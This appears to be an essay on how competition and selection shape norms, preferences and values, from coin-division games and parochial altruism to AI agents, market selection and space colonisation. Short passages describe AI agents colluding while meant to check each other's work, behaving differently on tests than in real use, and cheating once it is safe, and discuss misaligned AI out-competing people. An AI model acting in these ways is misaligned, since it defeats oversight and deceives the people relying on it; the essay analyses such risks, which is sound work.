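In a simple version of the models, two people divide 10 coins, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. If everyone looks alike, the population most likely settles on demanding 5. But suppose some people are blue and others green, and everyone learns from experience what to demand from each colour. If greens have learned to demand 4 from blues, a blue does best by demanding 6. If blues demand 6, a green who demands more than 4 gets nothing. Blues getting 6 and greens getting 4 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

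The size of the two groups can determine which one loses. Suppose only 10% of people are green. A green then meets blues nine times as often as a blue meets greens, so greens learn how to deal with the other group much faster. If strangers are at first equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6, then demanding 4 earns 4 coins on average, demanding 5 earns 3.3, and demanding 6 earns 2. The greens will therefore learn to demand 4 before the blues have learned much. Once more than five sixths of greens do this, a blue earns most by demanding 6 from greens.

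O'Connor calls this the cultural Red King effect. The effect can also reverse, so that fast learners benefit, if blues happen to start with low demands. AI agents that can tell which company's model they face could fall into the same pattern, and the smaller company's customers might then keep getting the smaller share.

Competition between groups probably wouldn't eliminate a norm like this. A 6–4 split and an equal split both hand out all 10 coins, so a group with the unfair norm is no poorer than one that splits equally. Competition could even favour unfairness when people need to take different roles. If a household needs one person to earn money and another to look after the children, a rule that assigns these roles by sex can prevent confusion, even if it always gives women the worse one. A group with this rule may do better than a group with no rule, although taking turns might work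 just as well.

A green who could earn 4.5 coins without dealing with blues would no longer settle for 4. Something similar may have happened to arranged marriage in Chinese cities. In a survey that Mackie cites, parents had chosen the partners of 54% of people who married between 1900 and 1938, 20% of those who married between 1950 and 1953, and 1% of those who married between 1977 and 1982. Economic development had given women and young men other ways to support themselves. Arranged marriage took much longer to end than footbinding, perhaps because parents had something to lose.

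### Generosity and war

People who raid their neighbours' cattle may be very generous at home. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) studied how self-sacrifice for one's own group could evolve together with hostility to outsiders. They call this combination parochial altruism.

The simulation had 20 groups of 26 people, under conditions meant to resemble those of early human foragers. Altruists gave up 0.01 units each to produce 0.02 for the group. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial people did not. Only people who were both parochial and altruistic would fight. Within a group, a person did better by being tolerant and not altruistic, and everyone started out that way.

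Two groups were more likely to be hostile if they had few tolerant members. Suppose fighters make up 70% of one hostile group and 40% of the other. Under the rules in Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the chance of war is the difference, 30%. In a war, the stronger group has a 65% chance of winning, and otherwise there is a draw. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, three quarters of the remaining losers die too, and the winners' children settle on their land.

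The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruistic, about 15% were parochial, and 4% were both. In the warlike state, about 85% were altruistic and about 85% were parochial, and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. War killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans. Chance events could move the population from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

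Choi and Bowles conclude that neither altruism nor parochialism could have survived alone in these conditions. For altruism, this follows partly from their assumption that groups could grow only by conquest, so a peaceful group whose members helped each other raised no more children than a selfish one. If generous groups could also grow by staying healthier or attracting newcomers, altruism might spread without war. Choi and Bowles also say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist.

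Even so, competition between groups is more likely to strengthen parochial altruism than any of the other harmful norms, because groups that have it take land from groups that don't. In the simulation, larger groups and more migration made it rarer. Historically, a common authority has sometimes ended fighting between groups, though rival states today have no such authority above them. Families on both sides of the English-Scottish border raided each other for centuries. The raids died out after 1603, when the king of Scotland also became king of England and could punish raiders on both sides.

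### Hidden uses

Some scholars doubt that a custom can last for centuries without being useful. The economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed argue that duelling helped to show which gentlemen could be trusted, when this was hard to find out otherwise. Gates's evidence suggests that girls with bound feet could still work at home, and the binding may have helped to keep them at it. Other researchers have proposed that infibulation protected Somali herdswomen from predators by making the women harder to smell.

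Mackie answers the last of these by comparing places. Infibulation is also common among farmers along the Nile and educated people in cities, who don't herd goats. Gates's explanation holds up better under this kind of comparison, because footbinding varied with the work available to women. But the benefit it identifies went to the household, and the girl whose labour provided it could barely walk.

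In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued against presuming that traditional customs are useful. He accepted that many are, but thought researchers should have to show this in each case. He argued that some societies have kept practices that ruined their members' health, made many of them miserable or threatened the society's survival. One of his examples was Tasmania, where people gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish during thousands of years of isolation. Archaeologists disagree about whether this was a loss or a sensible adjustment. If it was a loss, the Tasmanians had no neighbours who could reteach them what they had forgotten.

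The people a custom harms may not recognise the harm either. Mackie describes interviews in which Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation said that urination was "normal", but when asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. They had lived with the effects since childhood, as had almost every woman they knew. They may have accepted the custom, but they didn't endorse it, because they didn't know what life was like without it.

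## Which preferences survive in formal models of competition

Norms last partly because people enforce them. Economists have also studied which preferences would last without enforcement, if people who want different things earn different amounts and the preferences of high earners become more common.

One game illustrates many of the results. Two agents meet, and each chooses whether to help the other. An agent that helps loses 1 point, and the other gains 3.

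| | The other agent helps | The other agent doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 2 | −1 |
| You don't help | 3 | 0 |

Like the coin game, this is a social dilemma. You earn 1 point more by not helping, whatever the other agent does, but two agents who both help get 2 points each instead of nothing.

### When like meets like

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) model a large population whose members meet in pairs to play a game. Members can have almost any preferences about how the game goes, and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. They act on their preferences, but only the points they earn determine how common those preferences become.

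Although preferences are hidden, people may still tend to meet their own kind. Suppose a new type of agent is very rare. If its members meet each other 40% of the time, while everyone else almost never meets one, the degree of assortment is the difference between these two probabilities, or 0.4. (F_ST is a similar measure for people who live in groups.)

Alger and Weibull prove that the preferences that best resist newcomers are those of someone who maximises

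(1 − *κ*) × *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × *π*(*x*, *x*)

Here *π*(*x*, *y*) is what a player earns by doing *x* when the other does *y*. The second term, *π*(*x*, *x*), is what the player would earn if the other also did *x*. It resembles Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. Alger and Weibull call a person with these preferences *homo moralis*, and *κ*, which runs from 0 (completely selfish) to 1, is their degree of morality. The *κ* that survives equals the degree of assortment.

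To see why, suppose a rare newcomer does *x* where everyone else does *y*. If assortment is 0.4, the newcomer meets another newcomer 40% of the time and earns *π*(*x*, *x*). The other 60% of the time, it meets a resident and earns *π*(*x*, *y*). Its average payoff is what a *homo moralis* with a *κ* of 0.4 tries to maximise. If the residents already do what is best by that standard, a newcomer can't earn more than they do by doing something else.

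In the helping game, if the other agent helps, a *homo moralis* values helping at 2 and not helping at 3 × (1 − *κ*), so it helps if *κ* is more than one third. If the other agent doesn't help, it values helping at 3*κ* − 1 and not helping at 0, which gives the same threshold.

Alger and Weibull calculate the degree of assortment in several situations. It is one half between full siblings and one quarter between half-siblings. It is 0.4 if schools teach different business values and 40% of graduates go into business with a schoolmate while the rest find partners at random. AI developers could have the same role as the schools. If 40% of an agent's dealings were with copies of its own model and the rest with random agents in a large market, selection would favour helping, but at 20% it would favour selfishness.

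Alger and Weibull expect selection to produce a different degree of morality for each kind of interaction, so the same person might be generous at home and selfish in the marketplace. An AI agent that deals with copies of itself inside a company and with strangers outside it could likewise become very helpful to its copies and ruthless towards everyone else.

Even a high *κ* doesn't guarantee kindness. Alger and Weibull describe a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets half a point. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If both choose B, they get nothing. In a country where everyone chooses A, a selfish visitor chooses B, and the host gets 2 points. A visitor with a *κ* of 1 asks what would be best if everybody did the same, and so chooses A 60% of the time. The host then gets only 1.1 points on average, which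 is less than with the selfish visitor.

The theorem also doesn't cover people outside the game. Two sellers who each ask "what if we both did this?" will settle on the monopoly price, so a moral seller in this sense should charge more than a selfish one. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found the opposite when they trained one version of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to be a *homo moralis*. Under instructions that emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged much less. When the instructions hinted at collusion, both raised their prices, but the moral version raised them less. Perhaps the training, which used simple games about cooperation, trust and fairness, taught the model to be considerate in general rather than to follow the formula.

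Finally, the theorem establishes only that *homo moralis* can resist newcomers that behave differently from it. An agent that helps in the same way because its developer told it to, or because it hopes to be thanked, earns the same payoff and survives just as well.

### Agents that choose their partners

Alger and Weibull take assortment as given, but people and AI agents can often choose whom to deal with. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), agents can leave their partners for better ones. The winners are "parochial efficient" agents, who find each other and then play fairly and maximize their combined payoff.

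These agents prevail even when preferences are hidden, as long as agents carry visible labels. In every stable outcome, agents deal only with others with the same label, and they play efficiently within any label that might include parochial efficient agents. A model's name could serve as a label. If agents learned that others running on the same model were good partners, they might stop dealing with agents running on other models, and assortment would rise towards 1. That would favour cooperation among copies, but outsiders would not benefit.

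### When others can see what you want

In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared hidden and visible preferences in a population whose members meet at random. They found that any strict equilibrium is stable when preferences are hidden, however bad it is for everyone, but that only efficient behaviour can be stable when preferences are visible.

The stag hunt shows why. Suppose everyone hunts hare and earns 3 points. A few newcomers want to hunt stag, but only with each other. If they can recognise each other, they earn 4 points when they meet and 3 the rest of the time, so they spread. If they can't, a newcomer who hunts stag will almost always meet a hare hunter and earn nothing.

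Recognition needn't happen often. If the newcomers recognised each other in only one meeting out of 20, they would still gain a little and lose nothing. But recognition must be reliable. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signals are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often people receive those signals. A hunter needs to be more than 75% sure of a partner before hunting stag, so a hint that raises the chance from 1% to 2% won't change what they do. For AI agents, an occasional proof of what another agent will do could therefore matter more than a vague statement of values that is always available.

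When preferences are visible, agents can also gain by threatening to refuse a deal. Suppose two agents divide 10 coins, and some agents visibly refuse to take less than 6. The others adapt, so they get 5 from each other but accept 4 from a stubborn agent. Two stubborn agents get nothing. If a share *s* of the population is stubborn, stubborn agents earn 6 × (1 − *s*) on average and adaptable agents earn 5 − *s*. With only these two types, stubbornness spreads until *s* is 20%. Dekel and colleagues' result implies that some other type could invade this mixture, because coins are wasted when two stubborn agents meet. Until such a type appears, some agents benefit from being known as stubborn.

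### Agents that read each other's code

A program can read another program's code before deciding how to treat it, whereas people can only guess at each other's preferences. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs in a game with the same payoffs as the helping game.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, helps another program only if its code is identical to CliqueBot's. An agent that switches to cheating changes its code, so CliqueBot stops helping it. But CliqueBot doesn't help a cooperative program whose code differs from its own by even one character.

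DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will help it, and helps only if it finds one. Two DupocBots can help each other even though each must first prove that the other will help. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. "Both programs help" would be true if it were provable, because each program helps once it finds the proof. The proof therefore exists, and if the programs can search far enough, they find it and help each other.

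Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including one that always helps, one that never helps, and DupocBot, and let the programs with higher scores become more common. Every random starting population they tried became fully cooperative, even though there was also an equilibrium in which nobody helped. In most cases DupocBot survived alongside the program that always helps. That program scored as well as DupocBot while the cheats were gone, but a population of only unconditional helpers would have been easy to exploit.

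The programs then received only partial information about each other. Transparency was the share of a program's uncertainty about its partner's identity that this information removed. When programs had to be at least 80% sure that their partner was suitable, no program helped in any equilibrium at 47% transparency, but every simulated population became fully cooperative at 48%. Programs that had to be only 50% sure cooperated once transparency reached 14%, while those that had to be certain cooperated only at 100%.

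Transparency makes no difference if agents can cheat undetectably. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if an agent can always swap its program for another that looks the same but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as they would be without transparency. They note that tests have this weakness, because an agent known to customers only by its behavior on a set of test questions could behave differently on every other question. To deter cheating, the tests would have to be indistinguishable from real work.

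Even perfect transparency doesn't determine what programs will agree to. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a "folk theorem" under which programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the helping game, for example, program A could help half the time while B always helps, earning A 2.5 points and B 0.5. If each program stops helping when it sees any change in the other's code, B can't improve on this unfair deal by changing its program alone, because it would then get nothing. Cooperation between the programs may also harm others. Duclaux and colleagues use such cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work.

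In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can use code in this way. They asked models to read 239 short programs and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless ones.

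Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents tried to maximise their payoff, some tried to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some were told to deceive when it helped. The researchers used the average scores to calculate which type would spread. In a game about collecting coloured coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the helping game, a population of honest cooperators and a population of deceivers were each stable.

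This is weak evidence about what would happen in a real market, since the calculation uses one model and ten runs for each pairing. The agents' programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round, and later relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. The programs were also short enough to read, whereas a language model's values are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

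### Patience and accurate beliefs

In the models so far, successful types become more numerous. In models of market selection, the traders stay the same and wealth moves between them. The markets are complete, so traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event.

Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and make the same investments. Their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, so they value something they will get next period at 99% and 98% of its value today, respectively. In the main example in Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), the more patient trader therefore spends 1% of their wealth each period and the other spends 2%. After *t* periods, the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the other's is (0.99/0.98)^*t*.

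| Periods | Patient trader's wealth compared with the other's | Patient trader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 50% |
| 100 | 2.8 times | 73% |
| 500 | 160 times | 99.4% |

Accurate beliefs also help, because people who misjudge the odds buy too many claims on things that rarely happen. Blume and Easley combine the two advantages in a survival index:

index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

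The error is the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

If the traders bet on a fair coin, the patient one can be slightly wrong and still win. If the patient trader believes that heads comes up 55% of the time, their error is about 0.005 and their index is −0.015. A less patient trader who knows the true odds has a lower index, −0.020, and loses in the long run. Prices will then reflect the patient trader's false belief. If the patient trader believed the chance was 60%, their index would be −0.030 and the accurate trader would win.

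In early work, Blume and Easley found that the most accurate traders don't always win when everyone saves at the same rate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that the most accurate traders do win if traders choose how much to save and are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. In all such outcomes, only traders' discount factors (how patient they are) and beliefs determine who survives.

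The traders' other preferences, such as how much they dislike risk, don't affect who survives. The model doesn't specify what people want their wealth for, so a patient saver might be planning to build hospitals, temples or weapons. Someone with good aims can save as patiently as anyone else, which is one instance of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy. However, some good aims require spending money now. Someone who spends to feed people who are hungry today, for example, will own a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

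Pareto optimality is also a weak standard when people have mistaken beliefs. A person with mistaken beliefs may willingly make a series of bets that leaves them with nothing, and the outcome still counts as optimal because they judged each bet by their own beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different standard for these cases, under which restrictions such as borrowing limits can sometimes be an improvement.

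### Why AI agents may not fit the models

These models assume that agents keep their preferences, but Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's with a small set of training examples. Even without that training, the prices it set ranged from slightly above the competitive level to near the monopoly level, depending on its instructions. An AI trader also may not control how much it saves. If its owner withdraws 2% of the money every period, the agent's patience makes no difference.

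The effect of copying depends on the model. If, after 100 periods, the impatient trader in the example began using the patient trader's agent to decide how much to save, the ratio of their wealth would stay at 2.8 instead of rising to 160. Both traders would then save patiently, but wealth would stop becoming more concentrated. In Alger and Weibull's model, copying can strengthen selection for cooperation, because copies of the same agent may meet each other more often.

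However, Alger and Weibull's theorem establishes a population's stability only against rare newcomers. It doesn't cover a developer's update that changes a large share of agents at once.

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a claim that pays out if a particular AI model is withdrawn next March. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley explain how incomplete markets can let people with false beliefs win. If optimists push up the price of an asset, accurate traders may sensibly spend more now and save less, while the optimists save more and eventually own nearly everything.

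Blume and Easley also discuss competition between firms, which may be a better model of AI developers. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that the firms most devoted to profit may not survive when profits are uncertain. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends limits how much cash it keeps in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. A firm that cared less about its shareholders and kept more cash could outlast it. Efficient firms can also lose to inefficient ones, because prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, and this changes which firms are profitable.

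The patience result also depends on how fast the economy grows. Blume and Easley assume a limit on the total resources available in any period. They say their conclusions still hold if this limit rises slowly, but may fail if it rises too quickly. It might rise that quickly if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

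## Whether competition favours cooperation or growth for its own sake

In Blume and Easley's markets, a patient trader who wants to build hospitals does as well as an equally patient one who wants to build weapons. If all competition worked like that, good aims would be no handicap. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped to write Claude's constitution, argued in a 2025 talk that competition may not always work that way, because agents that want only to grow could beat agents that want anything else. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in another talk that year that competition made people kind and might make AI kind too.

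Carlsmith worries that competition would eliminate consciousness, pleasure and concern for the weak if the work didn't require them. The same fear underlies the scenarios in Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004), in which the survivors are fitness-maximisers, agents that do only what helps them survive and multiply. We can't easily tell what their lives would be like. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns against imagining how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families again, since a digital worker might feel differently.

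### Who works, and for what

Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents care about. Carlsmith expects machines to do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, so human labour will not be competitive in the long run. Human values could still be competitive if AI systems worked for people as the guard works for the parents. For example, an AI might make money in a ruthless market and give it to an owner who spends it on a garden.

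Getting an AI to pursue its owner's aims at all may take extra time and money, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith is more interested in a disadvantage that would remain even if engineers could give an AI any values for free. For example, an AI that won't lie would still lose sales that depend on lying.

### Races that nobody wants

Some competition hurts everyone in it. Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings on something else. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because nobody wants the waste. If the countries can make binding promises, they have good reason to stop building them.

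Technology might help them make such promises. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* mentions robots that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty, but each side would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for inspectors who check that a country is dismantling real nuclear weapons. The code had to look sound to expert readers but give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Assadi also doubts that AI systems could solve this trust problem by showing each other their code, because neural networks are so hard to read.

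Even perfect promises wouldn't help if one side enjoyed the race.

### Copying a ruthless rival

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a contest between people and AI systems that don't share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too.

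An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with happy people both need energy, factories and protection from attack. The second can act exactly as the first does until it has the resources, and only then act differently. So if agents with good values start with 70% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 70%.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, saw a conflict between keeping an AI under human control and letting it compete. An AI that defers to its owner may also defer to the owner's mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the AI should go by what its owner would want on reflection, which would include gaining resources in ways the owner couldn't have thought of. That works only if the AI judges what its owner would want well, and the owner may be unable to check whether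 it does.

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good agents could fall behind:

- They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The winning strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- They may have to protect human beings, who are fragile, while their rivals have nobody to protect.
- They may spend resources on making sure their successors share their values, while their rivals don't care.
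- Other values may be easier to persuade people of.
- They may stop to think while a rival rushes ahead, even into things the rival would regret if it thought about them.
- A rival may want growth for its own sake.

Some of these could be advantages instead. An agent known never to lie may find more partners, and people may be easier to win over to kindness than to cruelty. Carlsmith also admits that it is slightly unfair to compare good values with whichever rival would beat them. A great many value systems are possible, and the most dangerous ones matter only if somebody builds them or selection produces them.

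The problem of protecting people is harder to dismiss, because people would stay fragile however well their AI systems copied everyone else. If defending a city took a fifth of an AI's resources, a rival with no city to defend could spend a fifth of its own on weapons.

Carlsmith calls growth-only values "locust-like", though by the end of the talk he regretted the word because it suggests pests. These values are the hardest case for strategy-stealing. An AI that wanted to turn a galaxy into paperclips wouldn't burn that galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster unless a race forced it to, and it would gladly agree to call off the race. A growth-only agent would burn the galaxy even without a race, and it has no reason to make a deal because it wants to use up resources to expand.

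### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how a race to colonise space might shape the colonists. In his scenario, colonists land at a star, build up resources, and launch probes called seeds towards other stars. Whoever lands first keeps the star. Because colonies want different things and nobody controls them all, the colonies at the leading edge will eventually be those whose ancestors moved fastest.

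The number of seeds from one colony that can be expected to reach the next region is

*G* = (*R* − *F*) / (*C* × *A*)

*R* is the amount of resources the colony has accumulated by the time it launches, *F* is the amount required for the launching site, *C* is the amount required for each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. Near the frontier almost every star is unoccupied, so a seed that survives founds a colony.

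Suppose *G*, the average number of successors a colony leaves, is 2. A colony could then launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still leave more than one successor, so its descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Launching earlier remains an advantage until *G* has fallen to 1. At the very front, a colony that launches a million seeds can therefore expect 999,999 of them to fail.

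Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up and wouldn't stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. So even in this model, the fastest colonists leave behind resources that take too long to exploit, and slower settlers with other aims might later use them. Hanson says the paper doesn't consider these later waves very carefully. In a 2008 essay, he added that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

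Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that people who want to fill the universe with happy lives could expand just as hard as people who only want to expand, if they waited to create those lives until there was nowhere left to expand. Their probes would only have to carry some extra instructions. Shulman suggested that this load might slow them by a trillionth, so they would cover 9,999,999,999.99 light years while their rivals covered ten billion.

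Whether such a gap matters depends on its size. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light years apart, spread in all directions at constant speeds, and keep whatever they reach first. If one is a trillionth faster, it will eventually surround the other, but only at a distance of about 10 trillion light years. The expansion of the universe puts anything that far away out of reach, so the two would split what they could reach about equally. If one is 1% faster, it will confine the other to a ball about 1,000 light years across, a tiny part of our galaxy.

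Shulman's argument therefore works only if the good colonists are willing to burn nearly everything their rivals burn, at least early on. If they refuse to destroy a galaxy for 1% more speed, they could lose almost the whole universe. Hanson replied that racing first and using the resources later would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought this was less of a problem for a probe than for a person, because a probe can be programmed to have self-control.

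A more general claim, the grabby values selection thesis, is that some values encourage expansion more than others, so whoever ends up with the most territory will tend to hold those values. This is almost true by definition, but the effect could be strong or weak. Someone who wants to prevent suffering might delay settling a new colony to check whether it will contain any, while someone who counts only happy lives would expand without that delay. If both settle first and check later, they expand at about the same speed, and selection between their values is weak. The effect may be stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, because more variants compete there, but early lock-in of values would end that competition.

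### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge points out that living things have competed ruthlessly for billions of years without all becoming the same. Plankton live on sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism has a limited amount of energy, so becoming better at one thing usually means becoming worse at another. A very successful species also creates selection pressure for others to evolve ways of countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Carlsmith accepts that competitors don't form a simple ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

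This is good evidence against a future in which everything is identical. But parasites are diverse too, so it isn't evidence that whatever survives will be kind.

Millidge argues that competition can favour kindness because people who work together can beat people who fight each other. Affection and friendship hold cooperative groups together. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Many other mammals seem to have versions of these feelings. Societies then develop ideas such as duty and justice, which extend cooperation beyond friends. Millidge thinks liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because liberalism lets people who disagree work together. On this view, human values don't depend on competition being weak. When competition eases, traits tend to drift at random,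 and most of the changes are for the worse.

The research on villages and herders supports part of this story, but not the claim that competition is the main reason people cooperate. Carlsmith also warns against relying on the success of liberal democracy, because about a century of history covers very few of the possible political systems.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that cooperation and fairness tend to evolve where there are diminishing returns, and extends the argument to very advanced AI. If you have ten loaves and can eat only two, an eleventh isn't worth a fight. But this may not apply to an agent that values only growth. If it can turn each extra power station into more copies of itself, the hundredth is worth as much to it as the first. The paper also notes that exponential growth can't continue forever,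 because everything takes up space. That limits how fast the agent can expand, but it may also give the agent more reason to fight over the remaining space.

The spread of farming fits both Carlsmith's fears and Millidge's hopes. Assadi describes how farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because the same land could feed more of them, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Farmers still loved their children and helped their neighbours, so competition preserved cooperation even as it made people's lives worse.

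### Would AI systems meet Millidge's conditions?

Millidge expects cooperation to evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain from each other, remember who has cheated, and communicate well. The agents also must not be clever enough to work out exactly when cheating is safe.

Power can be equal enough for AIs to keep each other in check even when one is ahead. If one AI controls 40% of all computing power and six others control 10% each, the largest is stronger than any of them but weaker than all six together, so they can still punish it if they act as a group. If it controls 60%, they can't. Several AI systems could be evenly matched at first, but an AI can run as many copies as it has computers for, so one that gains more computing power can quickly outnumber the others.

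AI systems should have plenty to gain from each other as long as they do different work. Millidge worries that systems with a single fixed goal would have less to trade than humans, who want many things, while Carlsmith imagines a staple maximiser and a paperclip maximiser trading happily. They could both be right. If one system is better at mining and the other at making machines, both gain by trading, whatever they want the metal for. Once each can do everything equally well, they lose this reason to trade and just compete for the same metal.

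Reputations should be easier to track among AIs in one way, because an AI could remember a betrayal indefinitely. But an operator can withdraw an agent with a bad record and launch the same model under a new name, whereas a person who cheats can't easily change identity. Cooperation would then depend on a reliable way to identify the model or its owner.

Millidge expects AI systems to communicate far better than people do, perhaps by passing their internal states directly to each other. This is most plausible for copies of one model, because different models represent things differently and would need some way to translate. Millidge also thinks AI systems might read each other's minds well enough to make deceit impossible. We have many of our values partly to deal with cheats, so those values would then lose their original purpose, though Millidge thinks this might be a good thing.

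AI seems most likely to break the condition that computation is limited. People follow broad rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate when they would get away with it. A much cleverer AI might cooperate 9,999 times and cheat the one time it was safe. To do this, though, it would have to predict other AI systems, which might be just as clever. A gap in ability between the AI and those it deals with is therefore more dangerous than ability alone. That gap could be enormous between AI systems and people, though it may be small between AI systems.

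Cooperation could also undermine equality. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a ruler had to send out generals and tax collectors who might betray him. An AI could send copies of itself instead. Millidge thinks this could produce much larger minds made up of many smaller ones, and accepts that these larger minds might eventually merge into a single mind with no equals. Some parts might start multiplying for themselves, as cancer cells do, so such a mind would need defences against changes in values. Millidge hopes that minds would join only if the whole offered values they could share, but the minds that never joined would have no say.

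### What happens to the weak

Carlsmith's main reply to such hopes is that people are often not nice to those weaker than themselves. Humans cooperate with each other better than almost any other animal, yet they keep billions of chickens in cages, and the chickens have nothing to bargain with. If AI systems did all the useful work, humans might be in a similar position, as Hendrycks feared.

Some people care for animals and for strangers who can never help them in return. Millidge's account may explain why. If kindness is a rough rule that saves people from calculating the benefits of each friendship, it will sometimes extend to those who have nothing to offer. But then it depends on limited computation. An AI that needed little computation to tell useful partners from useless ones could be kind only to the useful ones, and competition would favour it because it wouldn't use resources on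 the rest.

Millidge also suggests making as many AI systems as possible share values that are good for humans. If someone then builds a paperclip maximiser, the other systems will have reason to band together and stop it. This could protect people even if they had no power of their own. But developers would have to give most AI systems good values to begin with, and those values would have to last. Competition would help enforce the values but would not be their source. Millidge would also like to connect human brains to computers so that people could take part directly in an AI society, which might give them more power. Nobody knows whether a human brain with a fast connection would have much to offer minds that think far faster.

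Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't simply let competition run, because there is a serious chance that a world of growth-only agents would be terrible. He allows that such a world might have some value. The agents would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, and perhaps any mind intelligent enough to reflect on itself is conscious. They might also form a changing ecosystem rather than endless copies of one design.

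### Attack and defence

Good agents can remain different from their competitors if they can hold on to what they have. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent this, as could strong coordination without one or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each community live as it liked.

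Assadi suggests multiplying the chances that each of these will fail to appear. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance of a world government, a 50% chance of strong coordination if there isn't one, and a 40% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18%. If competition would always decide the future in that case, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 18%. Such a future wouldn't necessarily be bad, but you would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to rule it out.

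In space, defenders might well have the advantage. Stars are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever arrived first could perhaps protect one with a small part of its resources. One reply to Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 80%, but that is a guess about weapons nobody has built. The most efficient structures might be too large to dodge an attack, and some weapons might make territory useless to both sides.

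A strong defence also wouldn't end the race for unclaimed territory. In Hanson's model, whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and the fastest colonists still take over the frontier. Similarly, a company whose customers never leave can give up some profit to sell an honest assistant, but a more aggressive company may still win most of the new customers. Defence protects good values best when their holders already control a large share of the territory or market.

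### When values and competition come apart

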